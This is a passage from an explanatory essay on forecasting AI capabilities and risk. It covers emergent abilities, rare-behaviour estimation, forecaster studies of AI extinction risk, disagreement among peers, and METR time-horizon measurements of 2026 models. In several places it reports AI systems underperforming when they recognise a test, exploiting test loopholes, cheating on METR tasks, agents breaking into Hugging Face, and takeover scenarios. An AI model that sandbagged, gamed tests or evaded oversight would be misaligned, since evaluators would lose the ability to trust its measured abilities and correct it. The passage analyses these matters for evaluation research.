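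This contradicts the strongest version of the sceptical view, which is that every jump disappears under a continuous score. But a tipping point can be gradual, with performance staying flat up to some level of loss and then rising at a moderate rate. No one could predict the rise from the flat part alone, but tests run often enough would still detect its start. Barnes's advice to test at every small step would work in that case, although a forecast made years ahead might not.

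An ability can also appear suddenly and still be predictable. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a model can solve only if it has enough layers, the successive stages in which it processes text. How many it needs depends on the problem's difficulty. The author calls this a very strong counterargument to the "mirage" explanation. But someone who understands the problem can predict that a model with too few layers will fail, and nobody has a comparable theory for hacking or deception.

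### Finetuning as an early signal

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) describes an attempt to forecast when models will gain an ability, using models that still fail at the task. The researchers used MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to compare models finetuned on a task with models given only a few examples of it in their prompt. With both methods, performance stayed flat until pre-training loss fell to a certain level, then improved. Finetuning moved this turning point to models that were weaker overall, and more finetuning data moved it further.

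This suggests a way to predict an ability before it appears. A developer finetunes several small models on different amounts of data, records how far each amount moves the turning point, and uses these shifts to estimate where it would be without finetuning. In some cases, the researchers could use this method to predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computation would have the ability.

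That is useful but modest. According to figures from Wei and colleagues, the version of GPT-3 that added three-digit numbers correctly 80% of the time used about thirteen times as much training computation as the version that managed 8%. The method also requires someone to name the ability in advance and find examples to train on. Those conditions are easiest to meet in a safety test for a specific skill, such as finding a certain kind of software flaw, and hardest to meet for an ability nobody has thought of.

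ARC had no access to this signal when it tested GPT-4 in 2022, because it could not finetune the model.

### Identical training runs with different results

Developers start each training run from random numbers generated from a value called the seed, so two runs with the same design, data and amount of computation can produce different models if their seeds differ. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, trained many small models with different seeds. On tasks that required a model to handle longer sequences than it had trained on, performance improved steadily with size for some seeds and jumped suddenly for others. Results tended to cluster around success or failure, and greater size changed the share of runs that succeeded.

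Suppose a training run has a 10% chance of gaining an ability at the smallest of five model sizes, and the chance rises to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at the larger sizes. A developer who trains one model of each size has a 57% chance of seeing only failures up to some size and only successes after it. The chart would show a sudden jump, even though the chance of gaining the ability rose steadily. A failure at one size would also be weak evidence that a second run at the same size would fail. Leading developers rarely learn how much luck was involved, because they can't afford to train their largest model many times.

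In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tried to predict the result of each run separately. He studied induction, a simple mechanism for continuing a repeated pattern. If a text contains "Ruth Miller" and later "Ruth" again, a model with this mechanism can predict "Miller". Part of the model usually learns to look back at the preceding token before the mechanism forms, and Howe tracked this as an early sign of induction.

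He trained 30 small models with identical settings and different seeds. All of them acquired induction, but at different times, between 5,650 and 7,400 training steps. At 6,500 steps, only some of the models had the ability. In the typical run, the precursor appeared about 975 steps before induction, roughly 85% of the way through the training it took for induction to form. The runs developed the precursor in almost exactly the same order as they developed induction. The training loss predicted that order just as well, but typically only 50 steps ahead, when the change was already under way.

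Howe then applied his forecasting rule, unchanged, to new runs. His predicted intervals contained the time when induction appeared in all 10 runs with a wider model and in 9 of 10 with a different artificial language. The rule failed when he changed the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each training step. Halving it more than doubled the gap between the precursor and induction. He replaced the fixed gap with a ratio, predicting that induction would appear about 1.19 times as far into training as the precursor. This new rule was right in all five runs of a further test, though five successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as 55%.

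The precursor also produced false alarms. Howe built a language in which looking back at the preceding token was useful in itself, and trained ten models on it that could not acquire induction. The precursor still appeared in all ten. He eliminated the false alarms by also requiring early signs in the model's behaviour.

These results show that an ability can be forecast even if it appears suddenly. But the forecasts covered only one well-understood mechanism in two-layer models, which Howe trained on artificial languages with a single graphics card. Howe says that most abilities of concern have no known precursor, and that leading developers train each model only once and have no comparable runs in which the ability cannot form. To forecast deception this way, a developer would first have to discover what forms inside a model before it learns to deceive.

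### Abilities that people discover after release

Better prompts can also make a model more capable after it has been tested, as Barnes warned. In chain-of-thought prompting, a user gets a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Wei and colleagues report that on mathematical word problems this beat ordinary prompting only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters. Testers who tried it on smaller models would have concluded that it was useless and so underestimated the larger ones.

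Two years after OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, researchers were still publishing new ways to make it reason, including one that drew out step-by-step answers without any worked examples in the prompt. Writing out steps lets a model work through a problem in parts and use more computation on it. A test that allows only an immediate answer can't measure how well the model would do if it wrote out the steps.

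Finetuning models to write intermediate results on a "scratchpad" started to help with eight-digit addition at only 40 million parameters. GPT-3 needed 175 billion parameters before it made clear progress on four- and five-digit addition from a few examples. The comparison is not quite fair, because the scratchpad models received extra training that GPT-3 did not, but it shows how far a threshold can move when the method changes.

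Ganguli and colleagues describe a related surprise with AI Dungeon, a text-based game whose makers had adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-play. Players found that the right inputs could get the model to discuss any topic. A developer may thus release a product for one purpose without realising how many other things users can make it do.

Bengio and colleagues report that gains in AI capabilities increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training, such as letting a model use more computation when it answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a modern agent as a model plus a harness, the program that writes the model's prompts, runs its tools and keeps track of its work. A company can improve the harness without changing the model, so a test with last year's harness may understate what the model can do with the new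 one.

A drawback of strong elicitation is that a model finetuned on thousands of examples of a dangerous task may succeed because of that training rather than an ability it already had. Whether this makes the test unfair depends on the threat. A criminal with the model's weights could do the same training, but a customer who can only send it messages could not. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can also add safeguards when someone finds a new technique, but it cannot recall published weights.

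### Behaviour too rare to appear in tests

Testers may miss some dangerous behaviour because it is very rare. Suppose a model does something harmful once in a million uses. Testers who run 10,000 trials have a 1% chance of seeing it. If customers then use the model a billion times, it should happen about 1,000 times. To have a 95% chance of seeing it before release, the testers would need to run about 3 million trials.

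If a behavior never appears in 10,000 trials, its rate could still be as high as about 0.03%, at 95% confidence. At a rate just below that, a billion uses would produce nearly 300,000 cases. Whether this is tolerable depends on what the model does and what it has access to. An insult in one conversation in a million is a nuisance, but an attempt to disable monitoring could matter greatly if it came from an agent with access to a company's servers.

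Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, looked for a way to estimate such risks without millions of trials. They estimated the probability that each test prompt would produce a harmful response, even when that probability was tiny. They then measured how the highest of these probabilities grew as they added prompts, and extended the trend to the number of queries expected after release. Engineers use similar reasoning to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels. In some tests, the forecasts held for up to a thousand times as many queries as the researchers had examined.

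The method assumes that people will use the model much as the testers did. A new kind of customer, a deliberate attacker or a new tool could create situations the test prompts did not cover. The simple arithmetic also treats each use as independent. If one unusual circumstance triggers the behaviour, thousands of copies could encounter it on the same day, and defenders would face many cases at once instead of a few each week.

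### Disagreement about predictability in 2026

Part of the remaining dispute is about what "emergent" means. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes these abilities as appearing abruptly, but raises the question of whether an ability should still count as emergent if it improves smoothly under a finer score. Such an ability could count under Wei and colleagues' definition, as long as smaller models lacked it and nobody could have predicted it from those models' results. Someone who reserves the word for a sudden change inside the model would say it doesn't count, but might still agree with Wei and colleagues about every measurement.

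Researchers agree more on how to check a reported jump. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, recommends replacing all-or-nothing scores with continuous ones where possible, separating easy problems from hard ones, varying the prompts, and looking for progress inside the model before it shows in behaviour. These checks can expose a false jump after it has been reported. Forecasting a real jump is harder, and the successful forecasts so far have been of abilities that researchers had named in advance.

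The uncertainty extends to AI progress as a whole. Bengio and colleagues think progress could plausibly slow or stop by 2030, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. They also describe current abilities as "jagged", because systems that answer expert science questions can still fail to count the objects in a picture. An evaluator therefore can't safely assume that a model that fails an easy task will also fail a harder one.

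They add that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release, partly because models can recognise when they are being tested (evaluation awareness) and partly because they exploit loopholes in tests. A finer score would not solve that problem. If a model performs worse when it recognises a test, its scores may show smooth, modest progress while its real abilities are already well above what they indicate.

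## Studies that brought worried and sceptical forecasters together

A good forecast of a model's abilities can settle an argument about danger only if both sides would draw the same conclusion from it. In 2022 and again in 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how people predict the future, had people who were worried about AI debate it with sceptics for weeks or months, but the two groups ended almost as far apart as they began.

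### The tournament of 2022 and the collaboration of 2023

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in contests to predict world events, and 89 experts on AI and other dangers. Participants had incentives to forecast accurately and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that at the end of the tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

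Some readers blamed the tournament's format. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about extinction, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them while discussing a dozen other questions. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore ran a smaller and more intensive study in April and May 2023. They recruited eleven sceptics who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasoning well. Nine of these were superforecasters. The eleven worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Most came through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, and through the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a leading threat.

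Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Participants debated on a forum and in about 35 moderated video calls, where each person had to summarise the other's view. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

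This is narrower than disempowerment, since people could be disempowered and still live comfortably. One worried participant lowered a forecast after deciding that part of it should count towards an AI takeover instead.

The median sceptic started at 0.10% and finished at 0.12%, and the median worried participant went from 25% to 20%. Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. But three of the six attributed their change to how governments and the public had reacted to AI that spring, just after the release of GPT-4, so the debate caused little of even this small change. By the end, the highest forecast among the sceptics was 2% and the lowest among the worried was 2.4%.

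The gap is far wider than the tournament's because the researchers chose people who disagreed strongly. It therefore doesn't show how common such disagreement is, but it does show how much remains after discussion. Misunderstanding does not explain the disagreement well, because when the researchers asked each group for the other side's best arguments, the answers closely matched what the other side had written. The worried participants knew that sceptics thought killing everyone would be very hard and would require many separate things to go wrong. The sceptics knew that the worried group considered alignment an unsolved technical problem that companies had commercial reasons to neglect. Rosenberg and colleagues allow that there may be a deeper kind of understanding than being able to summarise an argument, and that it may take longer to reach.

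The worried forecasters gave a median probability of 32% to an event in which AI kills more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period, while the sceptics gave 1%. Their disagreement therefore did not depend on whether a few people would survive in remote places.

### Which discoveries would move each group

Participants and researchers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030, and made forecasts on the most promising. They estimated the probability of each event, and the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if that event happened. The table gives the median answers to five of these questions, with the worried group's figure first. The worried group's starting estimate of the probability of catastrophe was 25%, and the sceptical group's was 0.1%.

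| Event by 2030 | Chance that it happens | Chance of catastrophe if it does |
|---|---|---|
| Testers conclude that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.1% |
| Experts chosen by the worried group accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% / 5% | 2% / 0.1% |
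| Major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 0.2% |
| The US economy grows by an average of at least 4% a year | 25% / 10% | 25% / 0.1% |

The first event is close to what the Alignment Research Center tested GPT-4 for. Of all the questions, this one did most to bring the two sides together. It was the crux with the largest expected reduction in disagreement for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a worried participant. If the event happened, the median sceptic would become ten times as worried. The median worried participant's view would not change, because that group disagreed about what such a finding would mean. Some thought it would show that dangerous AI was arriving early, and others thought it would show that testers were catching the danger in time.

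Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a sceptic, whom they call Blake, and a worried participant, whom they call Yael. Blake starts at 0.2% and Yael at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If testers find the dangerous abilities, Blake would move to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, widening the gap to about 30 points. If they don't, the gap would shrink to about 19 points. The researchers combine the two people's forecasts into a 22% chance that testers will find the abilities, and calculate that learning the answer should remove about 5% of the disagreement on average.

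Even that small figure depends on how one combines the forecasts. Yael thinks there is a 31.5% chance that testers will find the abilities. At that probability, the expected gap afterwards is still about 22.7 points, because a consistent forecaster who expected their own estimate to fall on average would already have lowered it. In percentage points, the expected gap shrinks only because the calculation also gives weight to Blake's lower estimate of the chance of discovery.

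Some answers should widen disagreement. Riley, who is worried, begins at 30% and would drop to 15% if the alignment researchers halved their estimates, but rise to about 34% if they did not. Claire, a sceptic, begins at one in a billion and would stay there either way. Both think the researchers probably won't halve their estimates, so the gap between Riley and Claire will most likely widen.

For each group, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was about the views of people like themselves. The worried participants would shift their views with those of alignment researchers. The median sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1% if the median superforecaster came to put the chance of extinction at 5% or more. Rosenberg and colleagues think this probably reflects trust in those people's reasoning, since a change of mind would suggest that surprising information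 had come to light, but they could not rule out conformity.

Several much-discussed developments, including faster economic growth and a US law requiring tests before deployment, would not change the median forecast in either group. The exact ranking is uncertain because there were so few participants, and many of the forecasts took ten minutes or less. The researchers asked about one event at a time, so their results don't show how much forecasts would change if several surprising events happened together.

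### How the same evidence can widen a gap

Blake and Yael would move further apart even though they agreed on what had happened and which conclusion it supported. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, shows why this can happen without either of them making a mistake.

Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 1% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe and Omar thinks there is a 20% chance. They then see evidence that both consider five times as likely if the danger is real than if it isn't. To update, each multiplies their odds (the chance that the danger is real divided by the chance that it isn't) by five. Ruth's odds go from 1:99 to 5:99, or about 5%, and Omar's go from 1:4 to 5:4, or about 56%. The gap between them grows from 19 percentage points to about 51.

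| Pieces of evidence seen | Ruth | Omar | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 20% | 19 |
| 1 | 5% | 56% | 51 |
| 2 | 20% | 86% | 66 |
| 3 | 56% | 97% | 41 |
| 4 | 86% | 99% | 13 |

Omar's odds are about 25 times Ruth's in every row. This is hard to see in percentages, because multiplying the odds by the same amount changes a percentage little near 0% or 100% and a lot in the middle. Omar reaches the middle first, so the gap between their percentages widens, then closes as Ruth catches up. Enough evidence will bring their percentages together, provided each piece is independent of the others. A single alarming incident may push them further apart, even if Omar and Ruth interpret it the same way.

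Reassuring evidence instead brings Ruth and Omar closer together. If the evidence is five times as likely when there is no danger as when there is, Ruth's estimate falls to 0.2% and Omar's to about 5%, which leaves them less than 5 points apart. Blake and Yael would move closer for the same reason if testers found nothing.

Real participants also disagreed about how strong the evidence would be. Yael's forecasts imply that a discovery of self-replication is about 1.5 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not, while Blake's imply a ratio of only 1.1. When people disagree about this ratio as well as their starting points, more evidence may not bring them closer to agreement. They would first have to agree on how much each kind of result should change their forecasts, preferably before they see it.

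### Powerful AI on similar dates, danger on different ones

Both groups in the 2023 study expected very capable AI this century. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90%, and the worried participants 88%, that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The groups differed over what would follow. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force that determines the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the eleven sceptics answered "never".

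That question comes closer to disempowerment than the one about catastrophe, but is still imperfect. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* asked whether the question covered people who defer to AI advisers that truly represent their interests, or who gradually turn themselves into artificial minds. Neither would necessarily be an unwanted loss of control.

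The sceptics had several reasons for expecting a delay of centuries. A long tail of awkward tasks might still need humans after AI had mastered most of the work, as with self-driving cars. Robots might lag behind, and an AI system would need physical abilities to gather physical resources. Society might also decide not to use the AI it had built. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely deployed, compared with 4% in the worried group.

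The two groups' forecasts were much closer over a thousand years. The researchers asked about a set of bad outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the population, and very low human well-being. The median worried participant thought there was a 40% chance of at least one of these by 3023, and the median sceptic thought there was a 30% chance. The worried participants placed most of the risk before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over later centuries. Several sceptics disliked being called sceptics because they considered even a 1% risk high. One thought policy should be the same whether the chance of losing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%.

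### Forecasts that have come due

Some of the tournament's short-term forecasts can now be checked. The superforecasters had expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the experts in 2030, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025. The You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a secondary summary, describes a September 2025 follow-up that found both groups had badly underestimated progress. The superforecasters had given the benchmark results that occurred a probability of only 9.7%.

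This should lower confidence in how well the sceptics can foresee AI's abilities. It is weaker evidence against their low estimates of the risk of catastrophe, because they already expected powerful AI by 2100 and doubted that it would have the goal of killing everyone or the ability to do so. Someone whose low estimate depends mainly on expecting slow progress has more reason to revise it.

### AI as a technology and AI as an agent

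The Forecasting Research Institute traces much of the dispute to beliefs that have little to do with AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried participants started from the extinction of large animals on most continents after humans arrived, and inferred that a less intelligent species does badly once a more intelligent one appears. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps.

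The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed a version of the first outlook in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to have profound effects, but over decades. Narayanan's slides of the same title separate the invention of a method, such as a language model, from the products built on it, such as an AI code editor, their early use, and the adaptation of society around them. Individuals can soon build simple apps with the editor, but organisations and laws have to change before society gets the full benefit. Each stage has its own speed limit. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) gives the example of air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology even though everyone can see the drawbacks.

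Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI can't remove such obstacles by improving its own design, because the obstacles lie outside the AI system. They also distinguish capability from power. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), summarising the essay, writes that people and organisations will keep control, and that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI. Narayanan and Kapoor do not think this is especially difficult, and believe that people can control AI systems without first aligning them. They therefore mainly contest two of the four parts of a disempowerment threat, access and the failure of oversight, and can accept almost any result of a capability evaluation.

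The rival outlook treats a sufficiently advanced AI system as a new kind of agent. *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, describes companies using AI to automate AI research, which speeds up progress until the systems far exceed human ability and humans can no longer check the systems' goals. In one ending, misaligned AI takes over and kills nearly everyone. In another, the leading company slows down in time. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers cannot choose an AI system's goals because they grow it through training instead of designing it, and that a superintelligence with almost any goals acquired this way would have no reason to keep humans alive.

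Narayanan and Kapoor see a hospital that takes ten years to approve an AI system as evidence that institutions limit what the technology can do. But Yudkowsky and Soares think the delay would restrict only a system that sought approval, and not one that could get money and computers by hacking, bribery or persuasion.

Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested, which weakens the argument that slow adoption limits the risks. Their case against disempowerment therefore has to rest on their claim that control is achievable, which they acknowledge is largely independent of their claim about slow adoption.

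That fits poorly with their warning that seeking a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027* may produce an inconsistent mixture. A person can consistently believe that AI will take decades to change hospitals and farms, and that a misaligned system in a company's own data centre might do great harm much sooner. The essay *AI is not normal technology* (2026) suggests that the normal-technology view stays popular mainly because people would like it to be true, but even if that is so, it is no reason to think the view false.

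### What each camp would accept as a reason to change

After OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, interest in the normal-technology view surged among people who were disappointed by the model. Narayanan and Kapoor told these readers that they might have misunderstood the thesis. It predicts slow effects even if capabilities advance quickly, so neither a weak new model nor a breakthrough should change whether people accept it. Narayanan and Kapoor expected the world in 2027 to look much as it did in 2025.

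No new model would refute their view by itself, but it can be tested in a few other ways. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform teams of trained humans with simple tools at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They are also turning a project that compares AI agents into an early-warning system for abilities that could transform particular fields. They say that AI with such abilities will test their claims about outside barriers much more severely. Their argument implies that they should worry most about rapid change outside the laboratory, such as slow institutions starting to hand over important decisions to AI within months.

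In his reply to the essay, Alexander treats recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, as a crux. Narayanan and Kapoor barely discuss it, because they don't think it would overcome the outside barriers. Evidence that AI was speeding up AI research would therefore strengthen Alexander's case without weakening theirs. The two sides also disagree about things people could measure today, such as how fast AI is spreading. Narayanan and Kapoor want people to measure the present better before putting more effort into prediction.

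In 2021 Kokotajlo published a forecast called *What 2026 looks like*. Narayanan and Kapoor call its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but say that those about social effects mostly got even the direction wrong, which Kokotajlo has conceded. This record supports their claim that social effects are harder to foresee than capabilities, but it is also a reason to take his capability forecasts seriously.

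The worried participants of 2023 said that a theoretical solution to alignment would lower their median forecast from 25% to 2%. A language model that provably never described violence, whatever anyone typed, would lower it to 8%, because building one would require a much better understanding of how such models work. The same developments would leave the sceptics' median at 0.1%. Sceptics wanted to see real-world harm before they took the danger more seriously, such as an AI system swinging an election on its own initiative, or incidents in which AI killed growing numbers of people. Many of the worried think that such a demonstration might come too late.

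### How much weight to give an opponent

A worried and a sceptical participant may still disagree after they have read the same material and understood each other. Philosophers call two people epistemic peers on a question if they have equally good evidence and are equally good at judging it. In *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), David Christensen imagines two friends who work out their equal shares of a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. If they have been equally reliable in the past, neither has reason to think that the other made the mistake, and each should become much less confident in their answer.

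Adam Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) gives a general rule, the equal-weight view, for how confident you should be that you are right when someone disagrees with you. Leaving aside your reasoning on the disputed point, your confidence should equal the chance you would have given yourself, before looking into the question, of being right if the two of you came to disagree. For peers, that chance is one half.

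On this view, the two groups of 2023 should meet in the middle, but there is more than one way to calculate the middle. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%. The geometric average of the odds, which Rosenberg and colleagues used to combine forecasts of cruxes, gives 1.7%. With the ordinary average, the result also depends on whether people average before or after updating on evidence. If Ruth and Omar average their 1% and 20% and then apply the evidence that is five times as likely if there is danger, they reach 37%. If they apply the evidence first, they reach 30%. The geometric average of odds gives 20% in either order, which is an argument for using it, although it pulls the result strongly towards the sceptic.

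Thomas Kelly objects to the equal-weight view in *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010). Suppose the evidence supports 20%, and one peer says 20% while the other says 80%. If both must move to 50%, the peer who judged the evidence well has to change their estimate as much as the one who judged it badly, and the evidence no longer affects the conclusion. Kelly accepts that a peer's opinion is some evidence, but he thinks it should be weighed together with the original evidence, which can be strong enough to justify keeping one's estimate.

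Kelly's view allows someone to keep an AI risk estimate of 20% or 0.1% after two months of argument if the evidence supports it. But the participants disagree about what the evidence supports. A sceptic who discounts long theoretical arguments and a worried researcher who relies on them will each conclude that the evidence is on their side. Kelly may be right about what makes a belief reasonable, but someone who has misjudged the evidence cannot tell that they have.

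One difficulty with the equal-weight view is deciding who counts as a peer. Superforecasters have excellent records, but Rosenberg and colleagues point out that most research on forecasting skill covers questions that resolve within two years. The worried participants knew more about AI, and some also had strong short-term records. Elga considered a similar dispute, between two people who disagree about abortion. Because they also disagree about many related matters, each already has grounds to consider the other less reliable on the subject, so Elga's rule does not require them to give both views equal weight. Worried and sceptical participants likewise disagreed about how to treat theory, history and one another's experts.

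People can too easily use this to dismiss anyone who disagrees with them. A better test of reliability would use questions that both sides accept as fair and that do not assume the answer in dispute, such as forecasts of AI progress up to 2030. Neither group from 2022 did well on that test, which is a reason for both to be less confident and for the superforecasters to defer more to AI experts about capabilities. It is only a weak reason to defer to them about whether capable systems will be hostile.

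The number of people who hold a view is also weaker evidence for it than it seems. Eleven people who reach the same view separately provide much more evidence than eleven who learned it from the same essays and friends. If the errors of *n* equally accurate people have a pairwise correlation of *r*, their average is only as informative as that of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent people with the same accuracy. With eleven people and a correlation of 0.5, that is fewer than two independent people.

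Nobody has measured how correlated the estimates are within either group. But many of the worried participants came through the recommendations of one foundation and the movement around it, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters from a single tournament, whom the researchers had selected for their low estimates. Each group also said it would change its mind if its own experts did. A newcomer who asks ten members of either camp would therefore need to know how each one arrived at the estimate before counting it as a separate opinion.

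## Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol: models at the limit of the tests

In 2026, many arguments about how fast AI was advancing centered on one measurement, the time horizon. This is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, the non-profit that grew out of the team that tested GPT-4, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). By the summer of 2026, METR's tasks could no longer give a reliable figure for the strongest models, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did too well on them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated too often.

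### How METR estimates a time horizon

To measure how long its tasks take people, METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do them as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an AI agent then makes six attempts at each task. METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the length of the task, and the 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance.

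If the horizon is *h*, the curve puts the chance of completing a task of length *t* at 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*), where *β* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. An agent with a two-hour horizon and a *β* of 1 should complete 67% of one-hour tasks, 33% of four-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. It should reach 80% only on tasks of 30 minutes or less, so its 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon.

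A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

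METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, because they come with clear instructions and a program can check the answer. The people METR hires don't know the project beforehand, so they take longer than an employee who does. METR found that horizons grew similarly in other fields but differed greatly in length. Agents did much worse when people judged the work as a whole.

Some doublings of the time horizon are harder to achieve than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes people. He found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both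 are tenfold increases.

### At least 16 hours

METR estimated the 50% horizon of an early version of Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. When METR added the model to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

To find the task length at which an agent's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that, including many that the agent fails. It had few tasks that were long enough. METR (2026) noted in its February progress report that most of the tasks used in the original calculation had taken people eight hours or less.

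Suppose a test has only five 32-hour tasks. With a *β* of 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon has a 33% chance of solving each one, and a model with a 55-hour horizon has a 63% chance. The weaker model will still solve three or more about 21% of the time, and the stronger one will solve two or fewer about 26% of the time, so a score of two or three does little to distinguish them. Repeating the same five tasks helps less than one might expect, because agents tend to succeed or fail at the same ones each time. METR would need more long tasks, and each one requires paying someone for several days of work.

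### Why Anthropic restricted the model

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 mainly because the model was so good at finding software flaws and writing programs that exploit them. It gave access to selected organisations, including some that maintain widely used software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic's concern here, like OpenAI's with GPT-2, was what people might do with the model.

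Anthropic separately assessed the risk that Mythos Preview would act on goals of its own. It considered the model its best aligned so far, but also thought it carried more alignment risk than any earlier Anthropic model, though the risk was still very low. These judgements are consistent because greater skill and wider access can raise the risk even when a model behaves better. For example, if a new model misbehaves half as often as the old one, but is trusted with work where each failure does five times as much harm, the expected harm is 2.5 times as high.

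The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measured Mythos Preview's hacking ability more directly than a time horizon does. It built a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version completed it in 6 of 10.

Ten attempts are too few to tell how much better the later version was. The exact 95% intervals for the two success rates are 7% to 65% and 26% to 88%. If every step were equally hard and independent of the others, the two results would imply success rates of about 96.3% and 98.4% per step. That is arguably a small improvement in skill, but it would mean twice as many successful attacks on a company whose network was as weak as the simulated one. No defenders were trying to stop the model, so the test doesn't show how it would do against a well-guarded company.

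### The dispute over the trend

Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* argues that Mythos Preview was a break with earlier progress. It starts from the roughly 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months before, and extrapolates to 87 hours for Mythos Preview, an increase of almost three doublings. The post also cites Anthropic's system card, which reports that the model completed two of three AI research tasks that would each take an expert more than 40 hours. Three tasks are very weak evidence, since a model with a 30% chance of completing each one would complete at least two 22% of the time.

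Gary Marcus argued that the model was close to the existing trend. He relied on overall benchmark scores, while those who saw a break from it put more weight on performance on long tasks and on capability scores that Anthropic had calculated itself. A company's own scores may be higher than independent ones if it has optimised its models for the benchmarks it uses.

METR's measurement can't show whether the model followed the existing trend or exceeded it. If horizons double every four months, a model released two months after Opus 4.6 should have a horizon of about 17 hours. METR's estimate of "at least 16 hours" is consistent with that prediction, but also with a much larger jump.

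The trend had already become steeper before Mythos Preview. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that capabilities had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. A program can check answers in those fields, which makes it easy to train models on them. Epoch AI warned that capabilities might not have accelerated in the same way on work that is harder to check. Marcus could therefore be right that Mythos Preview was near the trend, even if the trend itself was cause for concern.

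A model can be on trend and still be the first to cross a dangerous threshold. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because it could attack software, and the model had that ability whether it arrived on schedule or six months early. An early arrival would still matter, because it would give defenders less time to prepare and make forecasts based on the old trend less reliable.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and three ways to score cheating

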